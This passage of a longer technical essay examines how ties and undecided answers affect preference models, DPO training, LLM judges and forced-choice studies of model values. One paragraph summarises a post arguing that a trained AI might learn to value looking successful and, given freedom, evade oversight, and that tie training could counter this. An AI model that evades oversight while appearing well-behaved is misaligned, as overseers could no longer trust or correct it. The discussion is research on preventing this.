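To compare the models, suppose two equally strong options should each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. That requires $\nu = 2$ in the Rao-Kupper model and $\delta = 1/2$ in Davidson's. If A is four times as strong as B, A's chance of winning is 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3, under Rao-Kupper and 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 4/7, under Davidson.

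| A's strength compared with B's | Rao-Kupper: win, loss, tie | Davidson: win, loss, tie |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 times | 6/9, 1/9, 2/9 | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 |
| 16 times | 89%, 3%, 8% | 76%, 5%, 19% |

If A is four times as strong as B, A wins six times as often as it loses under the Rao-Kupper model and four times as often under Davidson's. Rao and Kupper's judge declares a tie when her impression is weak. Weak impressions are the most likely to be wrong, so her remaining votes are more reliable. In Davidson's model, ties reduce both sides' wins by the same proportion.

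### Ties that do not come from closeness

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the ratio of the options' strengths, and ties are most common when the strengths are equal. This suits a rater who is indifferent because she sees almost no difference between two replies. McElfresh and colleagues' small-difference model, one of five they fitted to coin flips between kidney patients, is Davidson's model in different notation.

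Tie models fit conflict less well. They allow a slightly improved option to still tie with its rival, which is one symptom of conflict. But like Bradley-Terry, they use only the difference in value between the options, so they predict ties equally often for a trivial choice and an agonising one if that difference is the same. To tell these apart, the threshold for a tie would have to depend on the stakes, which a dataset of votes and ties does not record.

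Principled refusal breaks the assumption altogether. In Bigman and Gray's first study, nearly everyone who could ask for equal treatment of men and women did so, while those without that option chose to save women by almost nine to one. If the forced votes reflect the true gap, the Rao-Kupper model needs a $\nu$ of about 340 to produce so many ties. At that setting, an option 100 times as strong as its rival would still tie about three times in four, which would give absurd results for the study's other questions. A model with an ordinary threshold could fit the ties only by giving men and women nearly equal scores, which would misrepresent an objection to ranking them as a close preference.

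A rater can also favour a lottery between patients whose claims are far apart, as Taurek did when the choice was between saving one person and saving five. In Chatbot Arena, the frequency of ties also hardly depends on the gap between two models' ratings.

### What a tie does during training

During training, each record, including a tie, pushes the gap between the language model's scores for two responses up or down, with a strength that depends on the current gap. The pushes below follow from the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper, with their settings of $\nu = 3$ and $\delta = 1$, under which equal options tie half the time. In ordinary DPO, the push never exceeds 1 on this scale.

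| How training treats the tie | Push if the scores are equal | Push if A is ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As a win for A | 0.50 towards A | 0.12 towards A |
| As half a vote for each | None | 0.38 towards B |
| Rao-Kupper | None | 0.67 towards B |
| Davidson | None | 0.23 towards B |

If a dataset records a tie as a win, DPO drives apart two responses it had correctly scored as equal. The other three treatments leave equal scores unchanged and pull unequal ones together, so half-votes get the direction right without a special model. Picking the winner of a tie at random has the same average effect as half-votes. For example, when A is ahead by 2, a vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.12 and a vote for B pushes it down by 0.88, for an average push of 0.38 towards B.

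Rao-Kupper also changes how training treats wins. At equal scores, the gradient of a win with respect to the score difference is 0.75 instead of 0.50, because the winner's score now has to exceed the loser's by a threshold. The formula for wins is the same as the one Meta used for Llama 2, except that every win gets the same margin. An experiment that switches from DPO to Rao-Kupper therefore changes the treatment of both ties and wins, and any improvement may come entirely from the change to wins.

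Since equal scores preserve the starting model's odds, a tie doesn't give a rater the fair coin she may have asked for.

### The first experiments with tie-aware training

Developers often discard ties before using DPO. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs in which one response was rated "better" or "significantly better". To test the effect of keeping ties, Chen's team trained models to translate Chinese and French into English and to summarise posts.

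For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and a program called BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the one that scored slightly higher was nominally the winner. For summaries, people had already picked the winners, so the tied pairs were those with the closest scores in a first round of DPO.

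Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse but kept the models closer to their starting point. Models trained with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson version of DPO did about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to their starting point.

Dropping ties from training can leave a model poor at recognising them. Chen and colleagues tested models on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs for new Chinese sentences, using the Rao-Kupper formula to classify each pair from the model's scores. At the weakest of three penalties for drifting, a model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87.1 per cent of the clear pairs but 33.1 per cent of the tied ones. A model trained with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula recognised 74.5 per cent of the clear pairs and 71.7 per cent of the tied ones.

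The first model's average gap on the tied pairs was 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2. For most of these pairs, it predicted that one translation was almost certain to win. With Rao-Kupper training, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. A model trained without ties can score similar responses far apart because nothing in its training stops it from doing so.

These ties were all close by construction, so the experiment fairly tests whether the formulas work when their assumption holds. It doesn't test whether human ties meet that assumption.

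Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, approach the problem from the other side and ask what happens when raters who see a tie have to pick a winner. They assume that the raters follow Rao-Kupper and toss a fair coin when they would have reported a tie. They then prove that Bradley-Terry underestimates every gap that isn't zero. If $d$ is the true gap, the measured one is

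$$\hat d = d + \ln\!\left(\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}\right)$$

With $\nu = 2$, if one option is four times as strong as the other, the true gap between them is 1.39 and the measured gap is 1.25. With $\nu = 5$, at which equal options tie two thirds of the time, a true gap of 1 is measured as 0.58. The formula no longer applies if these raters tend to favour, say, the longer response.

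Small gaps between replies are common in real data. In one of the Anthropic comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of programme the user wants. The rater had to choose one, but the average gap between the replies' scores was only 0.003 across ten reward models trained by other researchers.

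Liu and colleagues built their formula into DPO as a correction for data without ties. A very small model trained this way on the Anthropic comparisons matched 60.4 per cent of new votes, compared with 53.3 per cent without the correction. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8 per cent of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7 per cent according to another. The correction never changes which response is ahead and uses no reports of ties, so it probably improves accuracy by changing how the model trains.

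They also had two language models, Llama and Qwen, mark ties in the same dataset. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties (about 0.5 per cent) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2 per cent). People mark ties far more often. The advantage of tie-aware DPO grew with the share of tied pairs in training and was clearest when every pair was a tie. A tie-aware model trained only on ties has little to learn except to stay as it is, so its advantage there mostly shows that forced votes on equal pairs harm the model.

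In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Rao-Kupper training on two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored by GPT-4. In one pair, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both score 8.5, but a widely used version of the data records one as the winner. Guo and colleagues counted equal scores as ties and made training sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties. The figures below are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

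| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The tie-aware method is ahead in every row, but its largest lead, nearly 5 points, comes from data without ties, so it must be due to the extra push the method gives to wins. For Llama 3, the best result is less than 0.1 points above the model's score before this training. These tests mostly measure what a model knows, so they are a weak guide to whether it has learned what people prefer.

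In one part of the study, Guo and colleagues used human ties, training Mistral on Chatbot Arena votes. Adding 17 per cent ties raised the tie-aware model's accuracy on new votes from 76.8 to 78.5 per cent and lowered ordinary DPO's from 77.5 to 76.3. On UltraFeedback, adding ties lowered the accuracy of both methods. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs. If that is its size, the gain on human ties is 25 pairs, which is encouraging but too small to support a firm conclusion.

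### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

More recent work uses ties to correct biases that forced votes can create. For example, if undecided raters' votes have trained a model to favour longer responses, developers can add pairs of equally good responses that differ in length and choose each winner at random, so that length doesn't predict the winner in those pairs.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They separate the features that make a response better from spurious features, which only correlate with better responses in the training data. DPO learns to rely on spurious features in two ways. If preferred responses are longer on average, giving weight to length improves predictions from the first training step. If length and quality are correlated, some of the weight that should go to quality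 goes to length. Both problems come from the composition of the data, so adding more data of the same kind does not fix them.

Matched ties interrupt both routes. The two responses are equally good, so there is no difference in quality to credit to length, and the winner is random, so neither length wins on average. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which proposes a different remedy for unwanted effects of style, points out that cancelling only the average difference would leave the second route open.

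Suppose raters comparing equally good responses pick the longer one 73 per cent of the time. From these comparisons, the model learns a gap of 1 in favour of the longer response. If the developers add an equal number of matched ties with random winners, the longer response wins 61.5 per cent of the combined votes and the gap falls to 0.47. With nine times as many ties as original votes, the gap falls to 0.09, and adding more ties shrinks it further but never to zero.

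Moya and colleagues are also concerned about more capable systems. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a July 2026 post about the paper, explains that an AI in training usually looks successful by being helpful, honest and harmless, but with enough freedom and ability it might look more successful by evading oversight. A system that had learned to value the appearance of success could then behave badly, despite behaving well throughout training. Tie training would weaken that value by pairing actions that are equally good but look different. The proof depends on an assumption about the stability of training.

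Such pairs are hard to find, since somebody has to judge that two actions are equally good. A commenter on the post considers judges who can tell only what looks good after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties chosen this way cannot take a system beyond the careful judges' standard, but they would still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth using. They note that a tie has no effect when the model already scores the two responses equally, so they pick the ties on which the model's scores are furthest apart. They test this with a small language model on two tasks.

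In the first task, the model recommends one of two hotels. A hotel's value depends on its price, distance and star rating, and on a fixed random amount. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, are associated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. To make a tie, the researchers copied the better hotel and replaced those seven details. In the second task, the safer of two responses always wins. It usually has more emojis than the other response in training and fewer in the test. A tie pairs the safer response with a copy without emojis.

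| Accuracy after adding 500 ties | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The researchers constructed every tie and knew exactly which features were irrelevant. Neither is true of ordinary preference data, where it is hard, for example, to make a reply shorter without removing something useful.

The results suggest a use for the ties that people report. The public reward model that Zhang and colleagues checked clearly favoured one response in many pairs that most annotators had called ties. The model needs the most correction on those pairs. Developers who drop ties discard this evidence, and those who force a choice may never collect it.

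Training on ties also suits one form of principled refusal. Suppose two patients differ only in sex, and raters decline to choose because they want equal treatment, not because the options seem close. If the developers record a tie, training pushes the weight on sex towards zero, as these raters want. But if the patients also differ in life expectancy, a tie would reduce the weight on that too. The system could also still favour one sex indirectly, through features correlated with sex.

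A rater's conflict can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose one reply is more accurate and the other is kinder by the same amount, and a rater who cannot choose between them reports a tie. Training then moves the weights on accuracy and kindness towards each other until they match, as if she had judged the two equally important, when she had only been unable to settle the trade-off.

### When random ties do harm

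Ties with random winners help in these experiments, but forced choice also produces them when indifferent raters pick at random. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested such ties as a form of damage to the data, replacing between 5 and 30 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs of equally scored responses and picking each winner at random.

Their own method treats every recorded vote as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, and uses the model's current scores to estimate which. If the scores strongly contradict the vote, training gives more weight to the reverse, and if the gap between the scores is unusually close to the average gap, it gives more weight to a tie. The table shows how often this method beat ordinary DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three benchmarks.

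| Random ties in the data | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| 5% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 68.5% |

The advantage grows from 8.3 to 18.5 points, with a dip at 10 per cent. Small differences between rows mean little, because one benchmark has only 80 prompts and its results varied by about 7 points between training runs in a separate check. The figures are also relative, so they do not show how much worse DPO became. Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to DPO lowers quality, and the two results together still suggest that arbitrary winners are harmful in ordinary use.

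This conflicts with tie training less than it seems to, because Cho and colleagues replaced informative votes with ties, while tie training keeps the votes and adds ties. Two responses with the same overall score may also differ in important ways, such as one being more honest and the other more helpful. Picking a winner at random then teaches the model an arbitrary preference about honesty. The responses in a matched tie, by contrast, differ only in features that should have no effect.

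The tests also reward different things. *Selective Tie Learning* reverses the irrelevant features in its test, so a model scores better if it ignores them. Cho and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, and a reward model that scores long answers higher would penalise a system that had learned to ignore length.

Their results give little reason to think that developers can recover ties without asking raters. Removing the tie category from the method lowered its average win rate on four benchmarks only from 59.0 to 57.6 per cent, while removing the category for reversed votes lowered it to 51.6 per cent. On the dataset with 30 per cent random ties, the method gave the tie category an average weight of 0.094 for the inserted pairs and 0.084 for the rest. A randomly chosen inserted pair would have a higher weight than a randomly chosen other pair 62 per cent of the time, compared with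 50 per cent by chance.

On MultiPref, the method's average tie weight rose with human hesitation, from 0.081 when annotators agreed on a winner to 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called a tie. These differences are far too small for the method to replace a tie button.

### Learning from people who say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si tested how much a learner gains when people can report indecision. Their simulated person has known weights, as before, and the learner tries to recover them from her answers. At an intermediate level of indecision, the errors in the learned weights after 100 questions were:

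| What the learner received | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 |
| A choice every time, with ideal forced answers | 0.16 |
| Choices only, with indecisive answers dropped | 0.34 |

The ideal forced answers are the same as in the earlier simulation's benchmark, where the person votes as Bradley-Terry predicts even when undecided. Reports of indecision still led to an error about 11 times smaller than these answers did. Dropping the indecisive answers did worst, with an error more than twice that of forced choice.

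An undecided answer can be more informative than a vote. Suppose two candidates are equal by a person's values. A single forced vote for A is misleading, and the learner needs many votes to establish that the true split is even. If she says instead that she is undecided, and the learner knows what makes her undecided, that one answer rules out every set of weights that would have given her a clear favourite.

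Dropping ties loses a lot of information because the learner selects the comparisons that should be most informative about the weights, usually ones whose answers it cannot predict. Many of those are also hard for the person, so dropping ties discards answers to the questions selected as most useful. A dataset of randomly chosen pairs would probably lose less.

The size of the advantage depends on generous assumptions. The simulated person reports her indecision honestly, and her answers follow the model that the learner uses to interpret them. Real people are less consistent, so the error of 0.014 is best read as an estimate of what would be possible if they reported indecision reliably. The ranking of the three methods may hold more widely, but a study with real raters would have to confirm it.

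### Dropping ties, half-votes or a tie model

In the two-option example at the start of this section, option A is four times as strong as B, so the true gap is 1.39. The table shows the gap each method recovers from a large number of votes. Each tie model has its own parameter that can be adjusted to fit.

| How the raters behave | Drop ties | Half-votes | Fit Rao-Kupper | Fit Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
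| As in Rao-Kupper (6/9, 1/9, 2/9) | 1.79 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| As in Davidson (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) | 1.39 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.39 |

Counting a tie as half a vote for each option makes the estimated gap between them too small, whether raters behave as Davidson assumed or declare a tie whenever the difference falls below a threshold. Dropping ties gives the right gap if Davidson's assumption holds, but exaggerates it if raters have a threshold. Modelling ties explicitly gives the right gap only if the model matches how raters behave. Votes on a single pair cannot be used to tell which model does, because both fit the shares of wins, losses and ties perfectly. Developers need votes on pairs with different gaps, so that they can see how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows.

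If ties are unrelated to how close two systems are in strength, as seems largely true in Chatbot Arena, dropping them is a reasonable way to measure the gap between the systems. Fitting a Rao-Kupper model would wrongly treat many of those ties as evidence that the systems are nearly equal. How ties are handled often matters little for the final ranking. *RENEW* (2026) found only a small and inconsistent difference between dropping ties and counting them as half-votes.

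Training a language model differs from measuring one gap because the model also scores pairs that nobody has judged. If developers drop ties, the model can't learn from them that a difference is unimportant, and Chen and colleagues' translation models gave tied pairs extreme scores as a result. Half-votes are the simplest way to teach this, and on average they have the same effect as the random winners in tie training. A Rao-Kupper or Davidson model can then adjust how strongly ties affect the scores, which is worth doing if developers have enough human ties to estimate $\nu$ or $\delta$ instead of assuming a value.

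These methods should not use every answer from an abstention button as training data. They should include ties between replies that say the same thing and refusals to choose when the only difference is sex. Ties from torn raters, "both are bad" votes and requests for a coin flip should be kept separate, which is possible only if the form recorded what the rater meant.

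## When the rater is a language model

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and developers call a model in this role a judge. For example, GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback scores that Guo's and Cho's teams trained on. Researchers also ask models to choose between two states of the world to find out what the models value. In both cases the model usually has to pick one option, so a model with no preference produces a spurious preference, as a person would.

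### Two ways to ask for a rating

Developers usually check a language-model judge against people before relying on it. They collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one "correct" rating and measure how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this check can fail when more than one rating is reasonable. A comment might be toxic if the writer was serious and harmless if it was a joke, or the instructions might not explain how rude a comment has to be to count as toxic.

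Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with "response set" elicitation, in which a rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. On a yes-or-no question, she can select "yes", "no" or both. A forced rating mixes together which answers she found reasonable, any mistake she made, and how she picked one reasonable answer over another. Earlier research had tried to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. Guerdan and colleagues add how the rater picks between reasonable answers. This is the tie-breaking lean, though they use a different name for it.

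Forced ratings provably cannot reveal which answers raters found reasonable unless the form has a separate option for every combination of reasonable answers. On a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A clearly defined "tie" does the same for a comparison. A rater who rejects the question still has nothing to select, because every response set contains at least one answer.

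Guerdan and colleagues want judges to match people's response sets because whoever uses the judge can then decide what to do about unclear cases. A children's website might remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while an archive might keep it.

### Agreeing on what is reasonable

The usual check can lead us to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people and Judge 1 agree completely that, of 100 comments, 20 are toxic, 50 are harmless and 30 could be either. When they have to pick one answer, people call the 30 unclear comments harmless and Judge 1 calls them toxic. Judge 2 gets 10 of the 70 clear comments wrong and never notices that a comment could be read either way, but it calls the 30 unclear comments harmless, as people do.

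| Comments on which the judge matches people | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer allowed | 70 | 90 |
| All reasonable answers allowed | 100 | 60 |

A developer who compares forced answers will choose Judge 2, even though Judge 1 would remove exactly the right 50 comments from the children's website. If the website uses Judge 2, all 30 unclear comments stay up, along with any toxic ones among its 10 mistakes.

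Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic. They asked the models each question ten times in both formats and found that the models differed greatly in how they broke ties. When a model's forced answer was that a summary was not fluent, the chance that "fluent" was also among its reasonable answers ranged from 10 to 53 per cent across models.

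Guerdan and colleagues report in the final version of their study, which covers nine commercial models, that the usual check can select a judge that performs as much as 31 per cent worse than the one selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced answers. When they used people's response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

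Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the human response sets in these tests, because the datasets contain only forced human ratings. They assumed some probability that a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose 20 raters in 100 call a comment toxic and 80 do not. If that probability is 0.3, 24 of the 80 would also accept "toxic", so 44 raters would find that answer reasonable. A website that removes comments when at least 40 per cent of raters find "toxic" reasonable would then remove this one, although only 20 per cent chose "toxic" when forced to pick one answer.

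The researchers tested the range of probabilities they found in the models, but people may break ties differently. The damage also depends on how developers measure agreement. Some measures compare the full spread of human and model answers instead of only the most common answer, and the best of these did almost as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a standard forced-choice measure picked the best judge. The mechanism is convincing, but 31 per cent was the worst loss in a partly simulated test, not a typical one.

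The remedy requires fairly little new data. In the same tests, 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how people break ties and to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Developers who already have a large forced-choice dataset would only need to ask raters to revisit a small part of it.

### How often a judge calls a tie

A language model judge given a "tie" option will not necessarily use it as people do. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Qwen marked about four times as many ties as Llama in the same dataset. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) found much larger differences, even between two prompts for the same model.

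In the study, 12 open-weight models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments from an online debate site. They judged which argument was stronger in logic, in rhetoric and in its contribution to resolving the disagreement, and could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". One prompt contained only the question. Another added three worked examples, including a tie. A third listed criteria to consider, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, and included an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the share of ties on logic for some of the models. Human raters called a tie in 14.4 per cent of these comparisons.

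| Model | Plain question | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |

The arguments were the same in every column, so a tie from Mistral-7B is little evidence of how close two arguments are. When the examples stopped it from calling ties, it chose argument B in 94.6 per cent of comparisons on logic and argument A in 85.3 per cent of those on rhetoric. Asking again would not have exposed the problem, because Mistral-7B gave the same answer in all three runs for every pair and prompt.

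Adding the examples also raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human votes from 27 to 39 per cent, averaged over the three criteria. But the correlation between its scores for the arguments and the human scores fell from 0.23 to 0.08, though the lower figure varied widely between criteria. A judge that always answers "B" will match the human votes for B, about 41 per cent of the total, without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. The plain question produced far more ties, but the few winners Mistral-7B named in response seem to have been more informative.

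The best judge, Llama-70B with examples, called fewer ties than the human raters. It matched 53 per cent of the human answers on logic but called ties in only 3.8 per cent of comparisons, so in at least 10.6 per cent it must have named a winner where the human rater called a tie. But only one person judged each pair, and another person might not have called the same ties.

Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as one win for each argument, twice its weight in half-vote coding. Suppose A wins six comparisons, B wins two and two are ties. Half-vote coding makes the total 7 to 3 and the Bradley-Terry gap 0.85, while counting a full win for each argument per tie makes the total 8 to 4 and reduces the gap to 0.69. If a judge calls ties in most comparisons, this choice can change the scores substantially.

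These models are well behind current ones, and newer judges may be more consistent. A developer can check by running a judge with several prompts on pairs that people have already compared, and measuring the tie rate separately from overall agreement.

### Asking a model what it values

Researchers studying a model's own values have no human answers to check its answers against. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to measure the values of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

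They then fitted a score to every outcome using a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\mu$ is an outcome's average score, $\sigma^2$ is how much the score varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The scores predicted new answers better for larger models. The largest models chose X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems.

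Newer models also give consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used the same question and let some models reason first, but they still had to finish with "A" or "B".

Consistency is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. Suppose a model has no preference between saving lives in different countries but always picks the poorer country when it has to choose. Its answers will never form a cycle, and a single set of scores will predict them perfectly. The answers would look incoherent if the model broke ties at random instead.

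Mazeika and colleagues also treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete. But an indifferent model would have complete preferences too, and a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it is unable to compare two outcomes.

### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed results concern human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's scores for different numbers of lives:

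$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

$N$ is the number of lives, $a$ measures how much the number matters, and $b$ is the score for a single life. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that scores the same as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and in a separate comparison, roughly ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model directly about such preferences may produce a denial. Similarly, most people in Damschroder and colleagues' interviews valued patients equally, despite what their answers about years of life implied.

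A slight preference could also produce a large exchange rate under this formula. If two countries have the same $a$, the rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. Suppose the gap in $b$ is 0.23 in Japan's favour and the two variances add up to 1. The model then picks one Japanese life over one American life 59 times in 100. If $a$ is 1, the exchange rate is 1.26 American lives for one Japanese life. If $a$ is 0.1, the rate is 10, though the model still picks one Japanese life over one American life 59 times in 100.

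In the second case, the model would also pick ten American lives over one American life only 59 times in 100. The ten-to-one exchange rate would then mostly reflect how little the number of lives affects the model's choices. The same rate could come from a model whose choices depend heavily on the number of lives and strongly favor one country over another, which would be much more worrying. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how often the model chooses each side, as well as the exchange rate.

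The forced choice matters most when both options involve the same number of lives. A model that values all lives equally has no reason to choose between one Japanese and one American life, so any habit that determines its answer will affect $b$. If it could answer "equal", the gap might disappear.

### Always answering "A"

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50-50 split, the same result as coding a tie as half a vote for each outcome.

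In one example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. If the sum rises to $10,000, it takes the money in both orders, and if the sum falls to $1,000, it takes the car in both orders. Averaging over both orders made the fitted scores better at predicting new answers from many models.

These results show that a habit of answering "A" does not rule out real preferences between other pairs. They are weaker evidence of indifference, because a rise of $7,000 could settle the choice for someone who was torn as well as for someone who was indifferent. In the small-improvement test, the $3,000 would rise by only a few dollars, which should be enough to make an indifferent chooser take the money.

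The model may also have a weak preference that its position bias hides. Suppose that without that bias it would choose the money with log-odds of 0.5, or 62 per cent of the time. A bias of 3 towards "A" raises the log-odds to 3.5 when the money comes first and lowers them to −2.5 when it comes second. The model then picks the money 97 per cent of the time in the first order and 8 per cent in the second. The average is 52 per cent, which looks like indifference.

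Researchers can avoid this if they can see the probabilities a model gives to "A" and "B". Averaging 3.5 and −2.5 gives 0.5, which recovers the preference exactly in this simple case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses such probabilities and points out that an indifferent model without position bias should give each label one half. It also requires two labels for the same option to have equal probabilities. Researchers could test this by putting one outcome under both labels, much as shoppers in the mock consumer survey chose between identical stockings.

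Swapping the order of two options cannot remove a habit that depends on the options themselves, such as picking the longer response or always picking the poorer country.

### Adding "equal" and "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models do not have to choose. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and called the results stated preferences. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflict, and ranked the values by the actions the models chose. They called these rankings revealed preferences, although the dilemmas were fictional and the models did not carry out the actions.

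The forced version required a model to pick a side, while the expanded version also let it answer "equal preference" or "depends". When models compared values in the abstract, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, several Llama models still mostly picked an action, Gemma-3-4B answered "equal preference" about 70 per cent of the time, and versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always gave a neutral answer.

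Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings and used rank correlation to measure how well the stated ranking matched the revealed one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
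| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values were close to guesses. When Llama could decline those comparisons, the preferences it still stated matched its choices in the dilemmas fairly well. The match also supports forced choice, because the dilemmas in that row allowed only two answers and still produced a ranking that agreed with those preferences.

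The third row is harder to interpret. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. A model that is neutral on 48 per cent of them states a preference on about 62, and one that is neutral on 90 per cent does so on 12. When both rankings are based on so few preferences, a low correlation may only mean that there is too little data. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case. The neutrality rate is still a valid finding, and a forced-choice study would have hidden it.

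### A hidden lean or an invented one

A model might answer "depends" because its training rewarded it for sounding neutral, and still favour one side whenever it has to act. Forced choice would then reveal a hidden preference. Or the model might have no preference until it has to choose. There is a similar dispute about Moral Machine players, who favoured executives in the scenarios but put the slider for status in the middle.

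Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models have hidden preferences. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore predict answers to open questions as well as choices between lettered options. But the painting question still requires the model to pick one, so the test does not show what it would do if it could decline.

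They could also predict the scores from the activity inside the networks, and GPT-4o's ranking changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. This is good evidence that the answers are not random. It does not show that the preferences exist without the forced choice, because a model with a consistent way of breaking ties could produce the same results.

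Other research suggests that the two-option format changes models' answers. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on measuring language models' cultural values, by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as evidence that forced binary questions produce artefacts and answers that depend heavily on framing. They also cite a study by Andy Liu and others that found models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the scores fitted to models' forced choices and their behaviour.

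I think the right question to put to a model depends on how the model will be used. If it will rank requests for disaster relief, it has to put somebody first, so a forced choice is a fair test of whom it will favour. A lean towards one country would do harm there whether or not it amounts to a value. If the model will advise people and can explain both sides, the answers it gives when "depends" is an option are a better guide. If it will divide a budget, researchers should give it the option of splitting the money equally and see whether the lean remains.

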